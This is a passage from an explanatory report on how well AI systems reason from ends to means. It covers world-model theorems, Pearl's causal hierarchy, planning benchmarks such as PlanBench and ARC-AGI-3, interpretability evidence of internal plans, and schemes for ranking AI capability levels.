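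The most obvious objection to the theorem is that no real agent is competent at every goal. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove a version of this for agents whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal. For any $\delta$ below 1, such an agent, if less than optimal, does worse than $\delta$ allows on some goal, perhaps a very deep one. They therefore test an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. An agent that fills in web forms may model the log-in page accurately and be wrong about pages it never needs.

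This objection changes what the theorem shows more than it refutes the theorem. The proof needs competence at only a small set of goals, and less may be enough in practice. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. Yet with more training data, the agents could handle deeper goals, and the models extracted from them had smaller average errors.

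In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves a related result for agents that do well on average over a set of test goals, including agents that choose partly at random. He also points out that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test. On this evidence, it is better to describe where an agent's world model is accurate, and how accurate it is, than to treat the model as something an agent either has or lacks.

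Another weakness is the assumption that the agent sees everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops this assumption for agents with $\delta$ below 0.5, but the result is strange. In a world where every state looks the same, a competent agent must still know the hidden probabilities, because its goals are defined by the hidden states. It could achieve a goal without being able to tell that it had. Cifuentes acknowledges that an agent needn't know the underlying world if its goals concern only what it observes, and that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false.

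### Containing a model and using it

The theorem is about the information in an agent's choices, and Richens and colleagues say it doesn't prove that the agent uses a model to plan. For example, an observer could use the method above to extract a world model from a huge table that lists a good action for every goal and every history, even though looking up an action in it involves no planning.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that including world models in the definition of reasoning confuses the information a system has with the computation it performs. Much reasoning, such as solving a logic puzzle, follows explicit rules and doesn't require learning how the physical world behaves.

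Means-ends reasoning requires a model in the weak sense of usable information about what actions lead to, though the model can be partial and needn't be learned. It also requires computation with that information. The older chess engine meets both requirements, since its rules specify exactly what each move does and it searches ahead. The huge table has the information but does no reasoning with it, so finding such information in a system's choices isn't enough to show that the system reasons.

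### Seeing, doing and imagining

The information also has to be of the right kind, because an action's effects can differ from what usually accompanies it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three layers. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives examples.

| Layer | Activity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | seeing | What does a symptom tell us about the disease? |
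| Intervention | doing | If I take aspirin, will my headache be cured? |
| Counterfactual | imagining | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? |

Means-ends reasoning needs answers from the second layer. Suppose a lever and a lamp are always in the same position, both up/on half of the time and both down/off the other half. Let $X$ be 1 when the lever is up, and let $Y$ be 1 when the lamp is on. Two models fit these facts:

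- A coin toss sets the lever, and the lever controls the lamp.
- A hidden coin toss sets both the lever and the lamp, and the lever does nothing.

Someone who only watches will see the same thing under both models, however long they watch. But if someone pushes the lever up by hand, the models differ:

$$P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1)) = 1 \ \text{ in the first, and } \ 0.5 \ \text{ in the second}$$

The symbol $do(X=1)$ means that someone sets $X$ to 1 instead of finding it at 1. In the second model, the hidden coin still decides whether the lamp is on, so pushing the lever makes no difference. An agent that wants light but has only watched the lever and the lamp can't tell whether to push the lever.

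Similarly, knowing the effects of interventions is not always enough to answer the counterfactual questions in the third layer. Suppose a trial finds that half of patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug may do nothing for anyone, or it may cure every patient who would otherwise have stayed ill and stop every other patient from recovering. The trial results would be the same in either case. But if a patient took the drug and recovered, she would have recovered without it in the first case and stayed ill in the second.

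Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that answers at a lower layer almost never settle all the questions at a higher one, a result called the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives the exact statement, in which the causal models that are exceptions form a set of measure zero. Roughly, a model picked at random would have no chance of being an exception. Higher layers do settle questions at lower ones. Counterfactuals determine the results of interventions, and *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes observing as an intervention that changes nothing.

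*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) finds that the missing information can grow with the square of the number of variables, even in simple networks of yes-or-no variables and with unlimited observations. Doubling the number of variables can therefore roughly quadruple the number of missing bits.

The theorem assumes that nothing else is known about the causes. Researchers often add assumptions, for example that no hidden cause affects both variables. In the lever example, this assumption would rule out the hidden coin, but someone would still have to know that the lamp doesn't move the lever.

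Training only to predict text doesn't necessarily confine a language model to the first layer, because text often reports interventions. Suppose the training text includes an honest report that someone pushed the lever up ten times and the lamp came on every time. If the hidden coin controlled the lamp, with a new toss for each push, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,024. The model has only observed text, but that text contains second-layer information about the lever. Such reports may still be wrong, or may not cover the case at hand.

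Systems that act can also carry out interventions themselves. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* gives multi-armed bandits as the machine-learning example of the second layer. In these problems, a program repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs and learns from the results. A language model with tools can likewise change one line of code and run the program to see what happens. An agent trained only on recordings of people pushing levers may lack this advantage, because a hidden cause could have influenced both the people and the lamps.

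Nayebi connects the hierarchy to the world-model theorem. If choosing an action counts as an intervention, an agent with a low average failure rate on his test goals must contain approximate answers to second-layer questions. Even perfect performance on those goals doesn't generally determine the answers to third-layer questions.

Richens and colleagues also find that an agent can pursue new goals in an unchanging world without knowing which of two simultaneous features of a state causes the other. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt implies that an agent needs this knowledge to adapt to enough changes in the world itself. Richens and colleagues suggest that agents may have their own version of Pearl's hierarchy, in which different capabilities provably require different degrees of causal knowledge. Such a ranking would rest on proof, as Chomsky's hierarchy does, but so far they have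 compared only these two capabilities.

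## How well do current AI systems reason from ends to means?

Programs have reasoned from ends to means for almost seventy years. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957 and described it in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1959). Its method, *means-ends analysis*, repeats three steps:

- Compare the current state with the goal and pick out a difference.
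- Look up an action that reduces this kind of difference.
- If the action is possible now, take it. If not, make its missing condition a new goal and go back to the first step.

This method solves a problem that Papineau's primate cannot. The primate is standing under an apple tree, with no apples to hand, when a leopard appears. The difference between the current state and the goal is the leopard's presence. Throwing apples drives leopards away but requires apples, so having apples becomes the new goal. Shaking a tree produces apples and requires only a tree, which is there. GPS would therefore shake the tree and throw the apples, even if nobody had given it a rule linking leopards to trees.

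The General Problem Solver (GPS) does means-ends reasoning by following fixed rules at every step, so a ranking with rule-following at the bottom and means-ends reasoning at the top would have to put it at both ends. The two grades can be separated by what their rules contain. A thermostat's rule specifies the response (if the room is cold, switch on the heating), whereas GPS has rules for finding a response. Even Papineau's top grade has the form of a rule, so the bottom grade should be "has a rule that specifies the response".

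The General Problem Solver (GPS) also skips the grade of learning from reward. It could find new means to an end without such learning because people supplied its actions and the table that linked them to differences between the current state and the goal.

Reducing one difference at a time doesn't always work well. Suppose block C is on block A, block B is on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A program that starts by getting A onto B has to take A off again before it can move B. If it starts by putting B on C, it buries A under B and C. The shortest plan moves C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B, which means interrupting work on one part of the goal to deal with the other. This puzzle is called the Sussman anomaly, after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman, and planning programs in the early 1970s had trouble with it.

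### Search, learning and imitation

Godfrey-Smith's diagram places trial and error before testing actions internally, but AI systems don't have to follow that order. In 1951 Marvin Minsky and Dean Edmonds built a machine that learned a simulated maze from reward. A few years later, the General Problem Solver (GPS) searched without learning. Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which he described in 1959, both learned and searched.

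Some later systems added imitation. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo (2016) first learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved by playing against itself, and searched ahead when choosing a move. AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned without the human games and played better. Large language models first learn to predict text that people wrote, which is a kind of imitation, and are then trained with reinforcement learning.

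Engineers can add or leave out a part without repeating the history that produced it. The fact that a program plans is therefore weak evidence that it learns from reward, so each ability needs its own test.

### Planning with disguised names

PlanBench is a set of planning tests for language models. Its best-known problems come from Blocksworld, in which a hand moves one block at a time to build a given arrangement. The prompt describes what each action requires and changes, so the model has the causal facts and only has to combine them.

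A model could also do well by remembering text about stacking blocks. To check for this, the researchers made versions of the problems with the same logical structure but different wording. Mystery Blocksworld replaces the names of the actions with misleading words such as "attack" and "feast", and another version uses random strings. A program that works only from the stated conditions and effects would do equally well on all versions.

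Early language models planned poorly. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-3 solved none of 600 problems with misleading names, and a version trained to follow instructions solved seven. With random names, GPT-3 solved one and the instruction-trained version solved five. *PlanBench* (2022) introduced the benchmark of that name and found that even GPT-4 fell short on most of its Blocksworld tests.

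OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was one of the first *reasoning models*, which learn through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. According to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), o1 solved 97.8 per cent of the ordinary problems, 52.8 per cent of those with misleading names and 37.3 per cent of those with random names. The random version also used a different prompt format, so the last two figures aren't strictly comparable.

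These plans take between 2 and 16 steps, so lucky guessing can't explain a score of 37.3 per cent. But o1 clearly depended on familiar words for much of its success. It was also much slower than Fast Downward, a conventional planning program. In one comparison in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), o1 took 82 seconds on average and solved about 41 per cent of the Mystery problems, while Fast Downward solved all 600 in about a quarter of a second each.

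PlanBench's main problems, which have three to five blocks, are now too small to test the best models, although *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) still drew on them. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp used much harder tasks, with up to 477 blocks and some plans of more than 1,000 steps. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from an international planning competition and checked every plan with a separate program. The language models had no tools, and the conventional planners had 30 minutes per task. The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each system solved.

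| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

When the names were disguised, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 41 per cent less often, GPT-5 26 per cent less often and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6 per cent less often. Names still help, but the best model depends on them much less than o1 did.

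The tasks were new, but the domains weren't. Gemini's chain of thought shows that it consistently recognised four of the eight disguised domains from their structure, including Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and never recognised the other four. With the disguise, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in those it didn't. If memories of the domains explained its success, the drop should have been larger in the domains it didn't recognise. The numbers are small, but they give no sign that Gemini's success depended mostly on recognising the domains.

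Results also varied by domain, which the total doesn't show. In a domain about tightening nuts with spanners, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 30. In a domain about planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Corrêa and colleagues note that the language models did particularly well where the actions follow a repetitive pattern.

A model can produce a long plan without a long search. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the towers from the bottom up. This strategy takes at most four actions per block and avoids the Sussman anomaly, because Gemini never has to take apart anything it has built. It is a good way to reach the goal, but a model can follow it without comparing many alternatives. Finding a shortest plan is harder, and conventional planners are still much better at it.

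### *The Illusion of Thinking* and its critics

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models and ordinary language models on four kinds of puzzle, each in a range of sizes. The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles, while the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both collapsed to almost zero.

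One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 31 for 5 disks and 1,023 for 10. The models failed at about the same size even when the prompt included a method for solving the puzzle. Their chains of thought got longer as the puzzles grew, then shorter near the size at which the models failed, although they had room to write more.

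The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Alex Lawsen wrote with the language model Claude Opus. Lawsen later described it as a joke and admitted that it contained mistakes, but two of its objections deserve an answer.

Large Tower of Hanoi puzzles need more moves than a model can write out. If each move takes 10 tokens, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 6,400 moves, which is enough for 12 disks but not for 13. Output limits can therefore explain failures on the largest puzzles, but not failures at eight disks, which need only 255 moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a partial replication, found that models still had trouble at about that size.

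The other objection is that some puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Six or more pairs can't get across in a boat that holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues counted the models' answers on these puzzles as failures. This objection holds up well. When *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* used only solvable puzzles, models solved some with more than 100 pairs.

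So most of the river-crossing collapse came from faulty items, while part of the Hanoi collapse was real. Even the real part may reveal little about how well models find means to an end. Lawsen reports in the reply that models did well when asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. A model that can write this program has found a means, even if it fails to carry it out by hand. As in the 20-step task described earlier, small slips could produce much of the collapse. A model that gets each move right 99 per cent of the time would solve the 8-disk puzzle only 8 per cent of the time.

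Newer models can produce much longer plans. Corrêa and colleagues found that several models produced valid plans of more than 200 steps. GPT-5 produced one of 1,729 steps, which is longer than the shortest solution to a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 10 disks.

### Plans inside models

A correct written plan doesn't show how the model arrived at it. Researchers can learn more by finding something inside the network that looks like a plan, changing it, and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.

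In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Patterns of activity that stood for "rabbit" and "habit" were already present at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. So although the model produces one word at a time, it did not wait until the last word to look for a rhyme.

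Suppressing the "rabbit" pattern at that point made the model write a line that ended in "habit". When the researchers inserted a pattern for "green", the line ended in "green", although that doesn't rhyme. The words leading up to the ending changed too, so that the line still made sense. This shows that the model had picked a possible ending in advance and used it to choose the words before it, but not that it compared several complete lines and took the best. The researchers warn that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

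In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) found more direct evidence of search in a network that had learned to play Sokoban from reward. In Sokoban a player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. The agent had no built-in world model or search procedure, and its training was as model-free as that of the simplest learner in the maze.

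The researchers trained simple classifiers on the network's internal activity to predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later step there, whether it would push a box from there, and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed a plan. The network improved this plan over several rounds of internal computation. It often extended routes forward from the boxes and back from their targets, and it dropped routes that turned out to be blocked. Letting the agent compute for longer before its first move improved its plans.

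They then tested whether the agent used the plan. In levels with a short route and a long one, they added the pattern for the long route to the network's activity, and the agent usually took the long route. This shows that the plan guides the agent's behaviour rather than merely accompanying its decisions. The evidence that the agent evaluates routes comes from watching the plan improve.

"Model-free" therefore describes how engineers train a system, which isn't enough to establish what the system ends up doing. An agent can count as a Learner because of how it was trained and as a means-ends reasoner because of how it behaves, at least within the one game it knows. Researchers can also use interventions like these to show, one system at a time, that an agent uses the information it has to plan, which they can't show with the theorem about world models.

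### Having an ability and using it

A system may fail to reach a goal because it can't work out the means or because it doesn't make full use of what it can do. Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They give a model a large task, such as building the highest tower it can from blocks whose heights it has to measure. They also test it on the parts of the task separately, including measuring the blocks and carrying out a plan. From these results, they estimate how well the model would do on the whole task if it used all its abilities. Goal-directedness is then roughly

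$$\frac{\text{actual score} - \text{random score}}{\text{score predicted from abilities} - \text{random score}}$$

Suppose random choices would score 20, and a model scores 65 when its separate abilities predict 80. Its goal-directedness is (65 − 20)/(80 − 20), or 0.75. If a weaker model is predicted to score 50 and scores 50, its goal-directedness is 1, because it makes full use of its abilities.

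Most of the models Everitt and colleagues tested weren't fully goal-directed. For example, a model may know how to average several noisy measurements but take only one. Prompts that urged the models to try harder made only a moderate difference. The result depends on how the researchers divide up the task. If a model lacks an ability they forgot to test, such as keeping track of many parts at once, its failure would look like a lack of effort.

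A model's score on a hard Tower of Hanoi puzzle may underestimate what it can do if it shortens its chain of thought with plenty of its token budget left.

### Unfamiliar games

PlanBench gives the model the facts about its actions, but in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, the system has to discover them. People can solve all of the benchmark's games, which are simple, take place on a two-dimensional grid, and come with no instructions or stated goal. The system has to explore, work out how the game responds, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win.

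The score compares the number of actions a system takes with a human baseline, so solving a game by trying everything earns a low score, and an ordinary person wouldn't score 100 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

Scores on the semi-private games, which developers can't practise on, rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a record of 30.16 per cent in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, reports two scores for the model on the same day, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

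The two scores come from different harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses a long history instead of relying on the model's notes to manage it.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent at every level of reasoning effort the testers allowed. On the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent, and it surprisingly did better with no private reasoning (35.2) than with a little (17.5). This may be because a model with no private reasoning has to put whatever it works out into its visible notes, where it remains available for the next move.

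Astra's play looks much more like means-ends reasoning than trial and error. In the Provider Adapter harness, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. In the Standard harness, it took notes on where objects were and how they behaved, and sometimes listed a series of moves in advance, such as extending one mechanism, retracting a second and then shortening the first. Astra was essentially building the table of actions and effects that people had to write for GPS.

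Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, welcomes these symbolic world models, which he has advocated for nearly a decade, but says the key question is how robust the ability is. The games can't answer that question because, as ARC Prize points out, their rules are deterministic and their goals are closed-ended. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence.

### The model or the whole system?

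OpenAI had raised the question of harnesses in July, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves from the record once it grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings its models have in ordinary use. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that leaving out each company's own settings keeps the comparison fair.

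A comparison between models has to at least hold the harness fixed. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its coverage had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent to Sol's 7.8, which is still a very large gain.

Newer results, if accurate, suggest that the harness can even change which model comes first. In November, ARC Prize's results table listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72, without stating the harness. *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report (Faisal, 2026), gives GPT-6.2 Astra 100 per cent with a provider adapter but 70.3 on the Standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2.

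No harness gives a score for the model alone, since some software has to show it the game and pass on its moves. Much of the difference between these harnesses is in what the model can remember. Means-ends reasoning combines facts learned at different times, and a model that has lost one of them can't combine it with the rest, however good it is at inference. The thirsty rats would also have failed if they had lost their memory of the chain. Astra's 99.9 per cent is therefore better evidence of whether it can reason from ends to means, and its 62.7 per cent of whether it can do so while relying on its own notes.

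Credit is harder to divide between a model and its harness when the harness includes tools. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a setup called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict where patrols would go. These programs did much of the searching, as GPS would have done, but Astra wrote them during the game because it needed them. If a person had put the same route-finder into the harness beforehand, the system could have made the same moves, but they would have been weaker evidence that Astra itself could find the means. An assessor therefore has to record whether the model or a person supplied each part, as well as what the whole system achieved.

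## How do the level schemes made for AI work?

Most level schemes for AI rank systems by how well they perform, how many kinds of task they can do, how much they do unsupervised or how much harm they could cause. These rankings don't depend on how a system selects its behaviour, so two programs that find equally good routes would get the same performance level, even if one searches a map and the other looks up stored answers.

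### Performance and breadth

One of the best-known schemes is *Levels of AGI* (2024), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches people across most or all mental work. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) summarise the levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. Each level compares a system with people:

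| Level | Name | Performance required |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | none |
| 1 | Emerging | about that of an unskilled person |
| 2 | Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | 90th percentile |
| 4 | Virtuoso | 99th percentile |
| 5 | Superhuman | better than everyone |

Morris and colleagues grade narrow and general systems in separate columns. On this scale, AlphaGo is a Virtuoso narrow system, while the chatbots of around 2024 were only Emerging general systems because their abilities were broad but inconsistent. A Competent general system would have to reach the 50th percentile on most non-physical tasks. Autonomy has its own levels, from AI as a tool to AI as an agent, because people can use even a very capable system as a mere tool.

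The percentiles depend heavily on who counts as skilled. Suppose 100 adults in a town of 1,000 can translate Polish contracts, and a program translates them better than 40 of the 100. It is at the 40th percentile of skilled adults, which is too low for Competent. But it also beats the 900 people who can't do the task, so it is at the 94th percentile of all adults, which would qualify it as Expert.

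Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think the two columns are too coarse, because generality comes in degrees. Their scale starts at G.0, for a system that can't do anything. G.1 is for a system that has mastered one task, such as a single game, and G.2 is for one that has mastered a family of related tasks, such as board games. A G.3 system works in several domains that need different abilities. G.4 covers most human cognitive domains, and G.5 covers all of them.

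They add three more scales. Autonomy, which they adapt from the levels used for self-driving cars, is the ability to act without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter to people. Goal complexity rises from a single, direct aim to many sub-goals that the system has to balance and put in order. They place four systems:

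| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These profiles give only a partial order. The Waymo car is ahead of Claude in autonomy and efficacy but behind it in generality, so neither ranks above the other. Claude ranks above AlphaGo because the two are equal in autonomy and Claude is ahead on the other three scales. But AlphaGo would easily beat Claude at Go. None of the four scales directly measures how well a system performs, which is mainly what Morris and colleagues wanted to rank.

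### Ranking by how systems learn

*An AI Learning Hierarchy*, published in Communications of the ACM, is closer to the ladders made for animals. It sorts machines into eight levels of "learning power", beginning with machines that can't learn.

| Level | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Basic automation | a radio that locks on to a frequency |
| 1 | Rule-based systems | the chess computer Deep Blue |
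| 2 | Supervised learning | a network trained on labelled faces |
| 3 | Unsupervised learning | a program that sorts telescope data into classes of its own |
| 4 | Generative AI | ChatGPT |
| 5 | Reinforcement learning | AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing itself |
| 6 | Human–machine interaction | a chess player working with a program |
| 7 | Aspirational AI | machines that understand and are conscious |

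Of the four systems described at the start of this report, the thermostat is at level 0, the older chess engine at 1 and the language model at 4. The program that learns a simple video game ranks above the language model, at 5. Means-ends reasoning has no level of its own, and the chess engine, which searches ahead, is only one level above the thermostat.

Under the definition, one machine is more powerful than another if, in a reasonable time, it can learn some task that the other can't. AlphaZero can learn to play Go at a level that a text-trained language model probably can't reach, but the language model can learn to translate, which AlphaZero can't. So each is more powerful than the other, which even a partial order doesn't allow.

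The levels also overlap. ChatGPT belongs at level 4, but according to the article, OpenAI finished training it with reinforcement learning, which is level 5. Level 6 describes people and machines working together, not a way of learning.

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes an older division of software agents that is closer to the contrast between rule-following and means-ends reasoning. Reactive agents follow rules that link conditions to actions and have no internal representation of their surroundings. A purely reactive agent can act only in situations that its designers fully considered in advance. Deliberative agents represent their surroundings in symbols and reason about what to do. But many agents are hybrids that react quickly for some purposes and plan for others, so a single label can hide the same mixture of habit and reasoning that experimenters found in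 rats.

### Named stages and numeric gates

OpenAI proposed five stages in 2024, which Communications of the ACM lists as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. The descriptions are very short. Reasoners do "human-level problem solving", agents can take actions, and the last stage is AI that does the work of a whole organisation.

The stages may be a reasonable guide to the order in which a company expects to build its products. They work less well as a ranking of abilities, because a system can have a later ability without an earlier one. A self-driving car, for example, takes actions but can't hold a conversation. The stages also have no set thresholds, so two people could easily disagree about when a model that helps with research becomes an innovator.

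Chojecki (2025) tries to supply pass marks in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*. The name refers to the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by how much energy they can use. Chojecki scores a system from 0 to 1 on ten axes and sets minimum scores for each level. These are the default minimums on five of the axes:

| Axis | Level 2 (self-improving AI) | Level 3 ("baby AGI") | Level 4 (full AGI) |
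|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Generality | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Planning | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Memory | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Self-revision | above 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

A level-2 system must also improve for at least seven days in a row in some domain. It must keep at least 80 per cent of its overall score for a week while the software around it changes, without human repairs.

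The overall score is a weighted geometric mean, so one low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. With equal weights, a system that scores 0.9 on nine axes and 0.1 on the tenth gets about 0.72, compared with 0.82 for an ordinary average. If the tenth score were 0, the overall score would be 0 too.

The scores are less objective than they look because they depend on anchors the assessor chooses. Each axis needs a low anchor, where the score is 0, and a high anchor, where it is 1. If a system's raw planning result is 0.62 and the anchors are 0.2 and 0.8, its score is (0.62 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2), or 0.70, which is just enough for level 3. With a high anchor of 0.9, the score would be 0.60 and the system would fall short of level 3. Chojecki wants assessors to publish the anchors and keep them fixed for a set period, which would at least prevent them from quietly changing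 what a level requires.

The gates also produce some odd rankings. A model that outperformed every living mathematician but never revised itself couldn't get past level 1, because level 2 requires some self-revision. The required autonomy doesn't rise steadily with level either. A fixed script at level 0, which is very independent because it does so little, must score at least 0.95 for autonomy on its own workflow, while a level-1 agent needs only 0.50 on bounded tasks.

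Chojecki's scale needs a set of tests that he describes but leaves to later work. His only results come from invented data, so he offers no evidence on how real systems would fare.

### The OECD's expert ratings

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that advises on economic policy, proposes measuring AI on nine scales based on human abilities, including language, problem solving, vision and manipulating objects. Its paper *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* criticises definitions like "outperforms 100% of humans" as abstract and hard to measure.

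A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts wrote the scales. Each scale has five levels, from problems that AI has already solved, such as keyword search, at level 1 to every aspect of the human ability at level 5. The group used formal tests, competitions and studies of particular systems where it found them. It relied more on judgement in areas with few tests, such as creativity and social interaction. Another 25 researchers reviewed the scales in late 2024.

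Relying on expert judgment is defensible, because leaving out every ability without a good benchmark would give a very lopsided picture. But it makes the higher levels hard to check. The OECD also acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, so level 3 on one scale isn't necessarily as demanding as level 3 on another.

The OECD gave these ratings on four of the scales:

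| Scale | Rating | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Language | about 3 | the best models knew a great deal but struggled to reason and to keep learning |
| Social interaction | 2 | ChatGPT with GPT-4o had a good memory for conversations but no body, no sense of identity and little social perception |
| Problem solving | 1 to 3, depending on the aspect | language models understood problems in everyday words but could solve only simple kinds |
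| Creativity | up to 3 | some systems produced valuable, new and surprising results |

Each level combines several abilities. The language scale, for example, has six dimensions, including knowledge, reasoning and the number of languages a system covers. Rating each dimension separately on five levels would allow 15,625 profiles, but the scale distinguishes only five. Sony's robot dog AIBO gets the same social level as ChatGPT, although AIBO has a body and a basic identity and is worse at solving social problems.

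Problem solving is the clearest case where systems don't fit the order of the levels. Conventional planning programs could solve level-2 problems better than people, but only if the problems were stated in formal terms. Language models could read a problem in everyday language, a level-3 ability, but the kinds of problem they could solve were closer to level 1. Each type of system had an ability the other lacked, as with the chess engine and the program that learns from reward.

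The OECD says its scales describe the state of the art rather than any one system. The ratings are therefore useful for following the field, but a level may include abilities that nobody has yet combined in one product. An employer who wants to know what a particular system can do needs the separate ratings.

The ratings are also old, since the OECD finalised them in November 2024, two months after OpenAI previewed o1. Gemini 3.1 Pro has since slightly outperformed a leading conventional planner in the planning tests described earlier, which is hard to reconcile with a level-1 rating for the kinds of problem language models can solve. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026, followed by regular ones. Because its scales are tied to human abilities, it can change the ratings without redefining the levels.

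### Levels that trigger decisions

Developers also use levels to decide which precautions a model needs. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for capabilities, such as hacking, that could cause severe harm. A model reaches High if it could make existing routes to such harm easier, and Critical if it could open up unprecedented ones. A model at High needs strong safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development.

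The developer has to pick a level even when the evidence is unclear. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hadn't established that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It applied the stricter protections anyway, because it could no longer clearly rule this out.

Suppose a developer sets the threshold at solving half of all hacking tasks of a certain kind. It can test the model on only a sample of these tasks, so it calculates an approximate 95 per cent range, which probably contains the model's true success rate.

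| Model | Tasks solved | Likely range | Can the developer rule out 50 per cent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 10 of 40 | 12 to 38 per cent | yes |
| Newer | 15 of 40 | 22 to 53 per cent | no |
| Newer, tested more | 150 of 400 | 33 to 42 per cent | yes |

The newer model moves up a level although its best estimate, 37.5 per cent, is well below the threshold. With ten times as many tasks, it moves back down, though the model hasn't changed. If the tests are so easy that a model solves nearly everything, the developer can't rule out much, however many tasks it runs.

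This is a sensible way to make decisions if underestimating a dangerous model is much worse than taking unnecessary precautions, but it is a poor way to measure capability, because some models at the higher level will have crossed the threshold and others will only have come close enough to cause doubt. A plot of the assigned levels over time may show a sudden step where capability rose gradually.

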